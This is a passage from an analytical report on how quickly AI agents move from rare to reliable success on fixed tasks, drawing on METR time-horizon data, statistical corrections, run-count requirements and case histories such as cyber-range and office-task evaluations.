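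Other models differ in consistency on the same 507 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of single runs, not far above GPT-5.2, but its estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 runs was 47%, against 12% for GPT-5.2. Because the tasks were identical, this difference must come from the agents, so the spread s is not a fixed property of a set of tasks. According to a Princeton tracker of agent reliability, agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently, and the gap between capability and consistency is substantial for every model it covers. An estimate of s from GPT-5's runs may therefore not hold for the agents that will complete the transition.

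A more direct test would compare agents of similar ability. If runs by two different models both succeed on the same task about as often as two runs by one model, the difficulty comes from the task. If they both succeed much less often, each model's blind spots are important. METR's public data on individual runs would allow this comparison.

Until someone makes that comparison, the 6 to 8 months that Zhao's medians imply for leading models is best treated as a lower estimate for a task like the eight-hour CUDA program. The estimate depends on runs being independent and blind spots persisting. If either assumption is wrong, the interval would be longer.

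### Retries and repeated success

How much an agent gains from retrying also depends on whether its success rate is for a single task or an average over a pool. On a single task with a 10% success rate, ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 65%, which helps if a test program can identify the successful attempt.

The same calculation doesn't necessarily hold for a pooled rate of 10%. If the agent always succeeds on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, nine more attempts at each task won't solve any more tasks. The next table shows the chance of at least one success in ten attempts at a task drawn at random from a pool with an average success rate of 10%.

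| Differences between tasks in the pool | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|
| None: the rate is 10% on every task | 65% |
| Spread of 2 doublings, task slope 0.85 | 43% |
| As large as GPT-5's results imply | 22% |
| Always or never solved | 10% |

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), a paper on the statistics of repeated runs, calculates the chance of success within k attempts separately for each task, by applying the formula 1 − (1 − rate)^k to that task's own rate. It adds that this chance describes only the current model, and neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after further training. An agent that solves a task once in ten attempts has shown that it can do the task, but how soon its successors will solve it nine times in ten depends on the slope.

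On a single task, retries can make 90% success possible much sooner. If an agent succeeds on 21% of single attempts, ten attempts have a 90% chance of including a success. With a slope of 0.85, agents take about 15 months to get from 21% to 90%, so anyone able to check ten attempts can have a working result about 15 months earlier. With a slope of 1.9, they can have it 7 months earlier. If the failures come from a model's blind spots, giving some of the attempts to a different model should help more than running the same one again.

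Some users need an agent to succeed every time, because they can't check the result or because one failure would do serious harm. In *The reliability gap*, Merlet Echavarría (2026) measured how the horizon changes when an agent must succeed in four out of four runs. According to Zhao, who cites the results, the 50% horizon fell by a factor of 2.33 on METR's original suite and 2.39 on version 1.1, averaged over models. An agent needs an 84% success rate per run to pass all four half the time, so if every task of the same length were equally hard, a pooled slope of 0.6 would shorten the horizon by a factor of almost seven.

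In Zhao's model, these ratios correspond to 1/k values of 0.61 and 0.63, which give a 10–90 interval of about 10 months. Merlet Echavarría used different samples and fits from Zhao and interpreted the ratio as a gap in reliability, without modelling what happens within a task. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents reach a 50% chance of four successes in a row about 4.5 months after they reach a 50% chance of one. If the tasks were equally hard, the delay would be 10 months.

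## Measurement noise and the error range

Some errors in the slope and doubling time bias the estimate of the 10–90 interval in one direction, while others only make it less certain. The known errors in METR's slopes mostly make the success curve too flat, which makes the estimated interval too long.

### Noise in human times

A task's assigned length comes from a few human timings or an expert's guess. In March 2026, METR compared different people's successful times on the same task and estimated that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. For guesses, it used tasks that an expert had estimated before anyone timed them, and found that 80% fall within a factor of 4.

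Averaging people's times reduces the noise. If their errors are independent, the recorded length of a task with two successful timings is usually within a factor of 2 of the true length. But by Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of tasks have only an expert's estimate, including 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The lengths are therefore least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the strongest agents.

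If an expert estimates that a task takes 32 hours, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because the suite has many shorter tasks to overestimate and few longer ones to underestimate. Agents therefore do better on these tasks than they would on tasks that really take 32 hours. The shortest estimates are more likely to be too low, so agents do worse on those tasks than they would on tasks that are really that short. Both errors make the slope of the success curve too small.

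If true lengths and errors both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, each recorded doubling of length corresponds on average to only

τ²/(τ² + σ²)

true doublings. Here τ is the standard deviation of the true lengths and σ that of the noise, both in doublings. METR's figures put σ at about 1.1 for a single timing and 1.5 for an expert's guess. If τ is 4.5, guesses shrink each recorded doubling to 0.9 of a true one. If τ is only 2, they shrink it to 0.64, and a true slope of 0.6 looks like 0.38. A top agent passes nearly everything short, so most of the information about its slope comes from a narrow band of long tasks, where the shrinkage is severe.

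Some of the apparent differences in difficulty that flatten pooled curves come from this noise. If an expert records a two-hour task as eight hours, the task looks unusually easy for its length. With the spread of 2.7 doublings that GPT-5's results suggest, errors in guessed lengths could account for about a third of the variance. Correcting the slope for noise and then applying the full flattening formula counts these errors twice.

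### Correcting by adding more noise

METR couldn't remove the noise from the human times directly, so it used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds more noise to estimate what clean data would show. METR made 200 noisier copies of its data at each of several noise levels, refitted the success curves and recorded how the horizons changed. It then fitted an exponential curve to those changes and extended it back to zero noise. With this curve, if doubling the noise variance raises a horizon by 56%, removing the noise should lower it by 36%, since 1/1.56 is about 0.64.

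METR's correction for Claude Opus 4.6 is about that large. The model's 50% horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, while its 80% horizon rises from 70 to 76 minutes. Putting both pairs into the shortcut from published horizons gives the slope before and after the correction:

before: 1.386 ÷ log₂(719/70) = 0.41

after: 1.386 ÷ log₂(458/76) = 0.54

Going from 10 to 90 percent success then takes 8.2 doublings instead of 10.7. At D = 3.6, that is 30 months instead of 38. METR also applied SIMEX to other fits, and its horizons give these intervals.

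| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | Interval before correction | Interval after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, its own slope | 38 months | 30 months |
| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 36 months | 26 months |
| Weibull | 32 months | 24 months |
| Logistic, slope shared by all agents | 27 months | 27 months |

The correction narrows the range across the four fits from 11 months to 6. The interval from the shared slope doesn't change, because both of its horizons fall by 6%. The shared slope uses every agent's results on tasks from seconds to 30 hours long, so noise in the longest tasks probably has little effect on it. This is another reason to prefer it to the newest model's slope.

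SIMEX gives rough estimates. When METR added as much noise as the data already contain, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150%. For the leading models, METR could not rule out that the right correction lowers the 50% horizon by anywhere from 0 to 60%, or that it raises the 80% horizon by up to 50%. Opus 4.6's interval would be 17 months with both corrections at their largest and 38 months with neither.

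Zhao also points out that SIMEX can't distinguish between two kinds of error. A person's timing scatters around the task's true length. But when an expert gives every task of a certain type the same value, the true lengths scatter around that guess, so tasks with high guesses aren't overestimated on average. Adding noise raises the SIMEX curve in both cases. When Zhao applied SIMEX to the estimates from repeated runs, the correction shortened the typical interval for leading models from 8 months to 7 on version 1.1 of the suite. If the errors are of the second kind, even that small correction is partly unjustified.

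A simpler check is to cap every task length at eight hours. METR found that this lowers recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15% and affects their 80% horizons less. For Opus 4.6, lowering the 50% horizon by that much and leaving the 80% horizon unchanged would shorten the interval by about 2 to 3 months. Some tasks probably do take longer than eight hours, and the cap understates their length. It also doesn't correct overestimates below eight hours, such as an expert's estimate of six hours for a two-hour task.

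### Distortions from the fit

Rare failures on very easy tasks can flatten a slope even more than noisy human times. Without Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, its 10-to-90 percent interval drops from 38 months to about 25.

Long tasks could counteract this, but the suite has none over 30 hours. Of the recent models METR tested, only Opus 4.6 has a much shorter 50% horizon without its failures on easy tasks, which METR attributes to it being closest to the suite's upper limit. Weaker agents fail many long tasks, and those failures constrain the lower part of their success curves.

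Zhao's fits to ten leading models are consistent with this. The seven models with horizons under six hours have slopes of 0.55 to 0.70 per doubling, which correspond to intervals of 23 to 29 months. The three with longer horizons have slopes of 0.42 to 0.48, or 33 to 38 months. Success curves could really be getting flatter as agents improve, but the change appears at lengths where the suite has few tasks and most of the recorded lengths are guesses. Until models can be tested on a suite with more long tasks, the slopes for models in the middle of the range are more reliable.

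METR's software also flattened slopes by penalizing steep ones, until a correction in March 2026 removed the penalty. METR's first figures for Opus 4.6, published in February, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, which imply that going from 10% to 90% success takes 12.0 doublings, or 43 months. The corrected figures shorten this by 5 months. Slopes derived from horizons that METR published before March 3, 2026 are still flattened by the penalty.

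These corrections can't be added together, because they all steepen the same curve. The capped fit with SIMEX accounts for both failures on easy tasks and noise in the task lengths, and it gives 26 months, the same as the worked case.

### Errors that move the dates but not the interval

The choice of tasks has a large effect on horizons and a smaller one on slopes. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from late 2025, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range that the leading horizons crossed that year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, but METR still put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks of between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity puzzles. One commenter estimated horizons using only the tasks near each length and found a similar trend. The error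 ranges were somewhat wider because this method leaves out the more distant tasks that a logistic curve also uses.

In a more recent case, when METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the change came from a few optimization problems in RE-Bench. But the 80% horizon also fell, to about 51 minutes, so the interval shortened only from 38 months to 35.

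ErnestScribbler's reanalysis from November 2026 also shows that systematic errors in human times would affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. METR treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in these times when estimating the horizons and the trend, accounting for small numbers of timings, failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. This widened the error ranges of the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%.

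A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at D = 3.6. If every human time is too long by that factor, the dates for 10% and 90% success on a task whose true length is known both shift by that amount in the same direction, so the interval between them stays the same.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

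### Combining the errors

The interval is 4.39 · D/β. For a product or a quotient, independent relative errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

error in interval ≈ √(error in D² + error in β²)

For the doubling time, take the fit in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, with its 4.3 months and 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. That corresponds to a standard error of about 8%. The slope has no comparable published error. Zhao's slopes for the ten leading models scatter by 16% around their average, and correcting a single model for noise can change its slope by 30%, so 25% is a reasonable allowance. Together these give

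√(0.08² + 0.25²) = 0.26

At a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 4.3 months, the interval is 31 months. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way on a logarithmic scale. Dividing and multiplying 31 months by e^(1.96 × 0.26), or 1.67, gives a range of 19 to 52 months. The range extends further above 31 months than below it because dividing the slope by a given factor adds more months than multiplying it by the same factor removes.

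| Error in D | Error in β | 95% range around 31 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 25% | 19 to 52 months |
| 0% | 25% | 19 to 51 months |
| 8% | 12.5% | 23 to 41 months |
| 25% | 25% | 16 to 62 months |

Knowing the doubling time exactly would shorten this range by about a month, whereas halving the error in the slope would nearly halve the range. The slope accounts for about 90% of the variance, so most of the effort should go into measuring it better. Timing people on more long tasks and adding tasks well beyond 30 hours would both help.

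The last row applies when the future trend is uncertain. The 8% error depends on horizons continuing to grow exponentially at one rate, but accelerating trends fit METR's data equally well. For a transition that starts several years from now, 25% is a more realistic error for D, and the trend then matters as much as the slope.

The formula also assumes that the errors in D and β are uncorrelated. If they tend to have the same sign, they partly cancel, and the variance falls by 2ρ times the product of the two errors, where ρ is their correlation. The errors tend to share a sign for two common reasons.

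- Distorted human times affect both. If METR did give harder tasks to stronger people, D and β could both come out too large by the same factor.
- A flattened curve for the newest model affects both. It lowers the slope and raises the model's 50% horizon, which makes the trend look faster.

The second case uses the growth from GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. The doubling time based on just these two models is 4.7 months, or 5.1 months (9% longer) with the SIMEX correction for Opus 4.6. Correcting only Opus 4.6's slope shortens the interval from 10 to 90 percent success by 23%, but including the change in doubling time reduces that to 16%.

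The cancellation disappears if the slope comes from one benchmark and the doubling time from another. To account for the cancellation, an analyst can randomly resample the tasks many times, use the same resampled tasks for every agent, and recalculate D/β each time. METR's published error ranges come from resampling too, but METR resamples separately for each model, which loses the correlation between the models' errors. Those ranges also leave out the noise in human times.

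### How many runs one task needs

The same questions arise when someone measures a transition directly by running successive agents on one task. METR makes six runs per task, so the only possible results near the thresholds are 0%, 17%, 83% and 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 10% succeeds at least once in six runs with probability

1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%

and an agent with a true rate of 90% succeeds all six times with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. Six failures are also weak evidence that a task is out of reach, since an agent with a 39% success rate fails six times in a row about once in twenty tries.

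The first recorded success often dates the 10% threshold too early, because each weaker model has a small chance of succeeding and these chances add up over many models. In the worked case, a new model is released every three months and gets six runs. The release just before the 10% point has a success rate of 6.3% and a 32% chance of at least one success. The one before that has a rate of 3.9% and a 21% chance. Counting all earlier releases, the first success comes before any agent reaches 10% about 63% of the time, and on average it comes five months too early. If three developers each release an equally good model every quarter, it comes too early about 95% of the time.

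Using the first perfect score to date the 90% threshold causes a similar but smaller error. A model with a 77% success rate has a 21% chance of six successes in a row, and one with an 85% rate has a 36% chance, so the first perfect score arrives about two months too early on average. The interval from the first success to the first perfect score is therefore about three months too long. Early successes are much rarer on a task with a single-task slope of 1.9. One lineage of models then has only a 16% chance of a success before the 10% point, and the first success is more likely to come late.

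More runs reduce measurement noise. For an agent with a success rate near 10% or 90%, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly 1/(0.3 · √n) after n runs. Multiplying this error by D/β converts it to months.

| Runs per model | At least one success at a true rate of 10% | Error in the date, slope 0.6 | Error in the date, slope 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47% | 8 months | 2.6 months |
| 20 | 88% | 4.5 months | 1.4 months |
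| 50 | 99% | 2.8 months | 0.9 months |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 2.0 months | 0.6 months |

The approximation is poor for six runs, which often produce no successes. Twenty runs are a sensible minimum to distinguish an agent that rarely succeeds from one that never does. If the slope is as low as 0.6, it takes around 50 runs to date a threshold to within about three months, the typical gap between releases.

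Testing many models can make up for fewer runs of each. An analyst can fit a straight line to the log-odds of success on the task against release date, using every model's runs, instead of looking for two threshold crossings. In the worked case, nine models come out during the 26-month transition. With six runs of each, the error in the estimated interval is about 29%, or 7 to 8 months. Adding three models from before the transition and three from after it, also with six runs each, reduces the error to 19%, or 5 months, with 90 runs in total. Running each of the original nine models twenty times would reduce it to 16%, but would take 180 runs. These figures assume that progress on the task follows a straight line in log-odds, without weaknesses that appear in some models and not in others.

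They also assume that the runs are independent. If the runs are correlated, n of them carry only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 runs are equivalent to about 7 independent ones. Zhao tested METR's data for such a correlation, but the test would have detected one of 0.1 only 5 to 13% of the time, so it may well be present. Launching the runs in several batches on different days is an easy precaution.

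## Checking the estimate against past tasks

Agents have already gone from rarely finishing one-hour software tasks to usually finishing them, so those tasks provide a check on the pooled estimate of 26 months. A few longer tasks have results for several successive models, which provide a check on the shorter estimates for a single task.

### One-hour tasks, 2023 to 2026

The next table applies a slope of 0.6 to horizons from version 1.1 of METR's suite.

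| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 minutes | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 50% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 90% |

The success rate rose from 9% with GPT-4 to 90% with Opus 4.6 in 35 months. The formula gives 31 months using the doubling time for models since 2023.

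The start of this transition is hard to date. GPT-4 falls just short of 10% success and GPT-4o just passes it, but they came out 14 months apart. Counting from GPT-4o, the transition took only 21 months. The 95% interval for GPT-4's horizon, 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, corresponds to a success rate between 4% and 13%, so the data can't show which model marks the start.

The 90% endpoint is less doubtful, although Opus 4.6's own fitted curve gives 81% on one-hour tasks instead of 90%. That gap equals about four months of progress at the worked case's pace. Most of it comes from the model's failures on very easy tasks. Without those failures, METR's horizons imply about 88% at one hour. The fit with one slope for all agents gives 86%. The table's 90% is slightly high because it combines a 12-hour horizon from one fit with a slope from another.

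Opus 4.6's success rate was therefore probably in the high 80s. Claude Mythos Preview came in April 2026 and probably had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which implies a success rate of 92% or more. If it was the first model to pass 90%, the rise from 10% to 90% took 37 months counting from GPT-4, or 23 months counting from GPT-4o.

The second half of the transition is a fairer test, because a forecaster could have predicted it in advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50% in February 2025. With a slope of 0.6, going from 50% to 90% takes 3.7 doublings, which is 26 months at the seven-month doubling time METR published in March 2025. The same report suggested three to five months per doubling for 2024, which gives 11 to 18 months. The actual time was 12 to 14 months, so the slope did well when combined with the faster trend, but a forecast using the seven-month trend would have been about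 a year late.

Every success rate in the table comes from a fitted curve, so the table can't show whether agents passed 90% of their runs on one-hour tasks. The raw rates for tasks of similar length agree only roughly with the curves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, where its horizon and a slope of 0.6 predict 42%. GPT-5's success rate on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours averages about 50%, as its horizon on the original suite predicts. Each range has so few tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap of 18 percentage points is not surprising.

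### Success at fixed human times

Nguyen and Fithian extend this kind of check to seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. For each length, they plot each AI system's fitted success rate, in log-odds, against its release date. An agent's horizon is the task length whose curve passes through 50% on the agent's release date. The farther apart the curves lie, the better the time a task takes humans predicts success. If the curves lie close together, longer tasks are barely harder for AI systems.

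In the shared-slope version, all the curves have the same shape and differ only in height, so METR's horizons are enough to estimate when each curve crosses 10% and 90%. The last column of the table shows each interval divided by 7.3, the number of doublings needed at a slope of 0.6.

| Human time | First model at 10% or more | First model at about 90% | Months between | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
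| 1 minute | GPT-3, May 2020 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 52 | 7.1 months |
| 4 minutes | GPT-3.5, March 2022 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 35 | 4.8 months |
| 15 minutes | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 29 | 4.0 months |
| 1 hour | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 21 | 2.9 months |

The time to go from 10 to 90 percent success fell from more than four years for the one-minute tasks to less than two for the one-hour tasks. It fell because the longer tasks went through the transition later, when horizons were doubling faster. Task length itself had no effect, since it cancels out of the formula. An estimate for the one-hour tasks based on the one-minute tasks would have been two and a half years too long.

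These figures are rough because the early releases were far apart. GPT-3.5 had a 6% success rate on 15-minute tasks, and GPT-4 had 24%. The trend must have crossed 10% between the two releases, so the 29-month estimate is probably too low.

Agents passed 10% success on four-hour tasks in September 2024 and on 16-hour tasks in April 2025. To reach 90%, they need time horizons of about 50 hours for the four-hour tasks and 200 hours for the 16-hour tasks, well beyond the length of the longest task in the suite.

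Nguyen and Fithian prefer a second version of the plot, based on their more flexible curve, in which the lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks lie close together because tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems. On this version, agents would reach 10% and 90% success on the two classes at nearly the same dates, so the table's separate rows for them would be misleading. The one-hour row is more reliable, though its start date still depends on agents whose horizons lay on the flat stretch.

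### Six tasks and two releases

Records of single tasks are much rarer. METR published one small set for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, two models released about ten weeks apart. Two of the tasks are from HCAST and four are from RE-Bench.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST: a research question, "which does worse" | 0% | 0% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
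| RE-Bench: reinforcement learning for a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: programming-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: a small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

Between the two releases, the measured horizon grew by 1.2 doublings. With the pooled slope of 0.6, that would raise a 25% success rate to 40% and a 50% rate to 67%. With the slope of 1.9 that GPT-5's results imply for a single task, the same gain would raise them to 75% and 90%. The three tasks that started at 25% or 50% improved by more than either slope predicts.

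However, these tasks are a biased sample. METR listed only the public tasks on which Opus 4.5 had not already succeeded in every run. This leaves out about 28 of the suite's roughly 34 public tasks, on which Opus 4.6 could only match its predecessor or do worse. The list also favours tasks on which Opus 4.5 was unlucky, and results on those would tend to improve on a second try even with the same model. And METR looked at the public tasks because they had an unusually large effect on Opus 4.6's horizon.

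On the private tasks, which make up most of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the horizon by only 5 to 10%. If that was true of Opus 4.5, its horizon on private tasks was about 5 hours 20 minutes, and the gain between the two releases was 0.4 doublings. At a slope of 0.6, this would raise a 50% success rate to 56%, so averaging the six tasks in the table would badly overstate how fast success rates rose on a typical task.

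The jumps could also come from training on the public tasks or from a particular strength in optimization. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The second explanation is more likely, because the RE-Bench tasks reward optimization and Opus 4.6 generally does well on such tasks. RE-Bench's pass thresholds may also have made the jumps more abrupt, since a moderate gain in quality can move nearly all of an agent's runs from failing to passing. The eight-hour CUDA task has a similar threshold, a required thirtyfold speedup.

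Cotra looked at a wider sample, the 19 software tasks in METR's data that take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and ten only some of the time, and it never solved the other five. If the success rate on each task rose quickly from near 0% to near 100%, few tasks would be in between at any one moment, but more than half of these were.

The method used for GPT-5's thirds also converts these counts into an interval. If "reliably" means in all six runs, the log-odds of success vary between tasks with a standard deviation of about 2.8. With a pooled slope of 0.6, that implies a slope of just under 1.2 for a single task, so going from 10 to 90 percent takes between 13 and 14 months. The sample is so small that moving three of the ten mixed tasks into the other two groups would reproduce GPT-5's thirds and shorten the interval to about 8 months.

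### Simulated cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs successive models many times on the same long cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the agent must break into and take over. The main range in the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview.

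| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 runs | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Going from 30% to 60% adds 1.25 to the log-odds, which would take seven or eight months at the pace in the worked case. Here it happened between two versions of one model. Each version had only ten runs, so the true change could be much smaller or larger. The result for GPT-5.5 also varies by source, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave it as 2 of 10 runs.

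The Last Ones was also harder than its length suggests. METR's curve for software tasks would give Opus 4.6 a 39% chance of success on a typical 20-hour task, and an agent with that chance would fail ten attempts in a row less than 1% of the time.

The step counts offer a rough test of the constant-hazard account. On average, Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. If each step carried the same risk of ending the attempt, models with those averages would finish the whole range in 22% and 46% of runs. They actually finished it in 0% and 30%. Some late steps are probably harder than the rest, which would keep the success rate near zero while agents improve on the early steps, then let it rise quickly once they can complete the hard ones. The evidence is weak, since an agent with a 22% chance of finishing would still fail all of ten runs about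 one time in twelve.

Success also depends on how many tokens an agent may use. On the institute's separate set of shorter cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 had a cap of 2.5 million tokens and solved five of the six tasks longer than eight hours every time. It solved the sixth every time once the institute removed the cap. A larger token budget can therefore bring an agent to 90 percent success on a task without a better model.

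The sharpest change came on Zero Energy, a harder range than The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June 2026, never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. The institute published these results on December 1, so this improvement in the best models took about five months at most.

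In the worked case, a 10% success rate would rise to about 20% in five months. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts, so its true success rate is unlikely to be below 78%. Even with a single-task slope of 1.9, the success rate would have risen from 10% to only about 61% in those five months.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol did not get the same head start, the two models faced different tasks and the comparison exaggerates the improvement. The range also had no security team to respond to the attack, and the institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Those conditions limit how far the result applies to real networks, but they don't affect the length of the transition if they were the same for every model.

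Before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks agents could complete at 80% success doubled every 4.7 months. With a slope of 0.6, going from 10 to 90 percent success would take 34 months at that rate. Both models beat this trend by a wide margin, so part of the speed on the ranges may come from faster progress in hacking generally, which doesn't require an especially steep curve on each range.

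### Why a benchmark rises more slowly than its tasks

A benchmark's score is an average over tasks that agents learn to solve at different times. Suppose agents take six months to go from 10% to 90% success on each of a benchmark's ten tasks, and they reach 50% on another task every two months. The benchmark's score then takes nearly 17 months to go from 10% to 90%, mostly because agents learn the hardest tasks long after the easiest ones.

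A benchmark's score rises more slowly when its tasks vary in length as well as difficulty. METR's slope of 0.6 already accounts for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. If task lengths also vary with a standard deviation of two doublings, the score rises as if the slope were 0.49. At 3.6 months per doubling, the score then takes 32 months to go from 10% to 90%, compared with 26 months for tasks of one length.

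Success rates on the institute's expert-level cyber tasks have risen through most of that range. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives slightly different figures for the advanced suite: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

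If the best score was 10% in April 2025 and 71% a year later, the same monthly gain in log-odds would bring it to 90% 17 months after April 2025. That is faster than METR's pooled slope predicts, but much slower than the change on Zero Energy. When Mythos Preview's expert-level average was about 70%, it solved all six of the longest tasks in the institute's shorter set every time. An average of 70% could therefore include many tasks that agents always solve and others that they still rarely solve.

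Scores can rise even more slowly near the top. The best score on SWE-bench, a collection of software issues, was about 64% in April 2025 and 75% in August, according to a comment on tdo's LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026. The log-odds rose by 0.13 a month over the first four months and by 0.06 a month over the next six. At the average rate over all ten months, going from 10% to 90% would take more than four years.

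A typical SWE-bench issue may take less than four years to go from rare to reliable success. By 2026 the strongest agents solved most of the issues, so further gains in the average had to come from the minority that were unusually hard for them or had faulty tests. An issue that agents started to solve in 2025 could have reached 90% long before the average did.

### Which estimate the record favours

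The pooled formula has worked well for groups of tasks of the same length. It gave about the right time for one-hour tasks to go from 50% to 90% success, provided the forecaster used the recent trend.

For a single task that agents already solve 10% of the time, 26 months looks too long, and a range of 8 to 14 months fits the less selective evidence better. The counts for Opus 4.6 on long tasks suggest 13 to 14 months, and GPT-5's thirds suggest 8. Success rates rose faster than either in several of the individual histories, but people mostly publish such histories when a model has done something striking. A task that went from 20% to 30% over the same months would attract little attention, so the estimate shouldn't be based on the fastest cases.

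METR's public data on individual runs would allow a fairer test. An analyst could take every task on which a leading model succeeded in 10 to 40% of its runs and count the months until a later model succeeded in at least 90%. Tasks on which no later model has reached 90% would have to stay in the sample, with the time elapsed so far as a lower limit.

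## Office tasks, where success barely falls with length

Task length affects agents' success much less in written office work than in software and hacking, where longer tasks are clearly harder. For office work, going from 10 to 90 percent success on a fixed long task appears to take about a decade.

### The MIT study

The main evidence comes from the July 2026 version of a study by Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech. They started with the 18,786 work tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. GPT-4 selected the tasks where a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and GPT-5 wrote self-contained examples of them, each about 150 words long. The results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. One example, splitting a restaurant bill three ways with different taxes on food and alcohol, takes a person five minutes, while another, designing a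 nine-month leadership program for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, takes a week.

For each example, five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 each gave a single response of up to 700 words. A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the five answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits, and counted as success. Of 60,845 ratings, 60% reached 7, 50% reached 8 (as good as an average worker) and 27% reached 9 (better than an average worker). The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person, and the median estimate was 2.75 hours.

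The log-odds of success fell by only 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length, or 0.08 per doubling. The next table compares that curve with one for a hypothetical software agent that has METR's slope of 0.6 and the same success rate at 2.75 hours.

| Human time | Office answers | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 87% |
| 2.75 hours | 60% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 37% |
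| 40 hours | 53% | 13% |

Mertens and colleagues call progress along a steep curve a "crashing wave" and progress along a flat one a "rising tide". When the curve is steep, a small improvement takes models from mostly failing to mostly succeeding on a narrow band of tasks, while on a flat curve it raises success a little at every length. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* describes the wave as a jump from almost never to almost always succeeding in a few years, which fits the 26 months of the worked case.

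How long the transition takes depends on how quickly horizons double as well as on how steep the curve is. The same software curve takes 51 months to rise from 10% to 90% if horizons double every seven months. Even a curve as flat as the one for office work could make that rise in 26 months if the horizon doubled about every 17 days.

### About eleven years from 10 to 90 percent

The earlier estimate of 54 doublings, or about 12 years, combined two different fits. Its slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase in task length comes from a fit to all 41 models, while its doubling time of 2.7 months comes from a fit to only the best models of each quarter.

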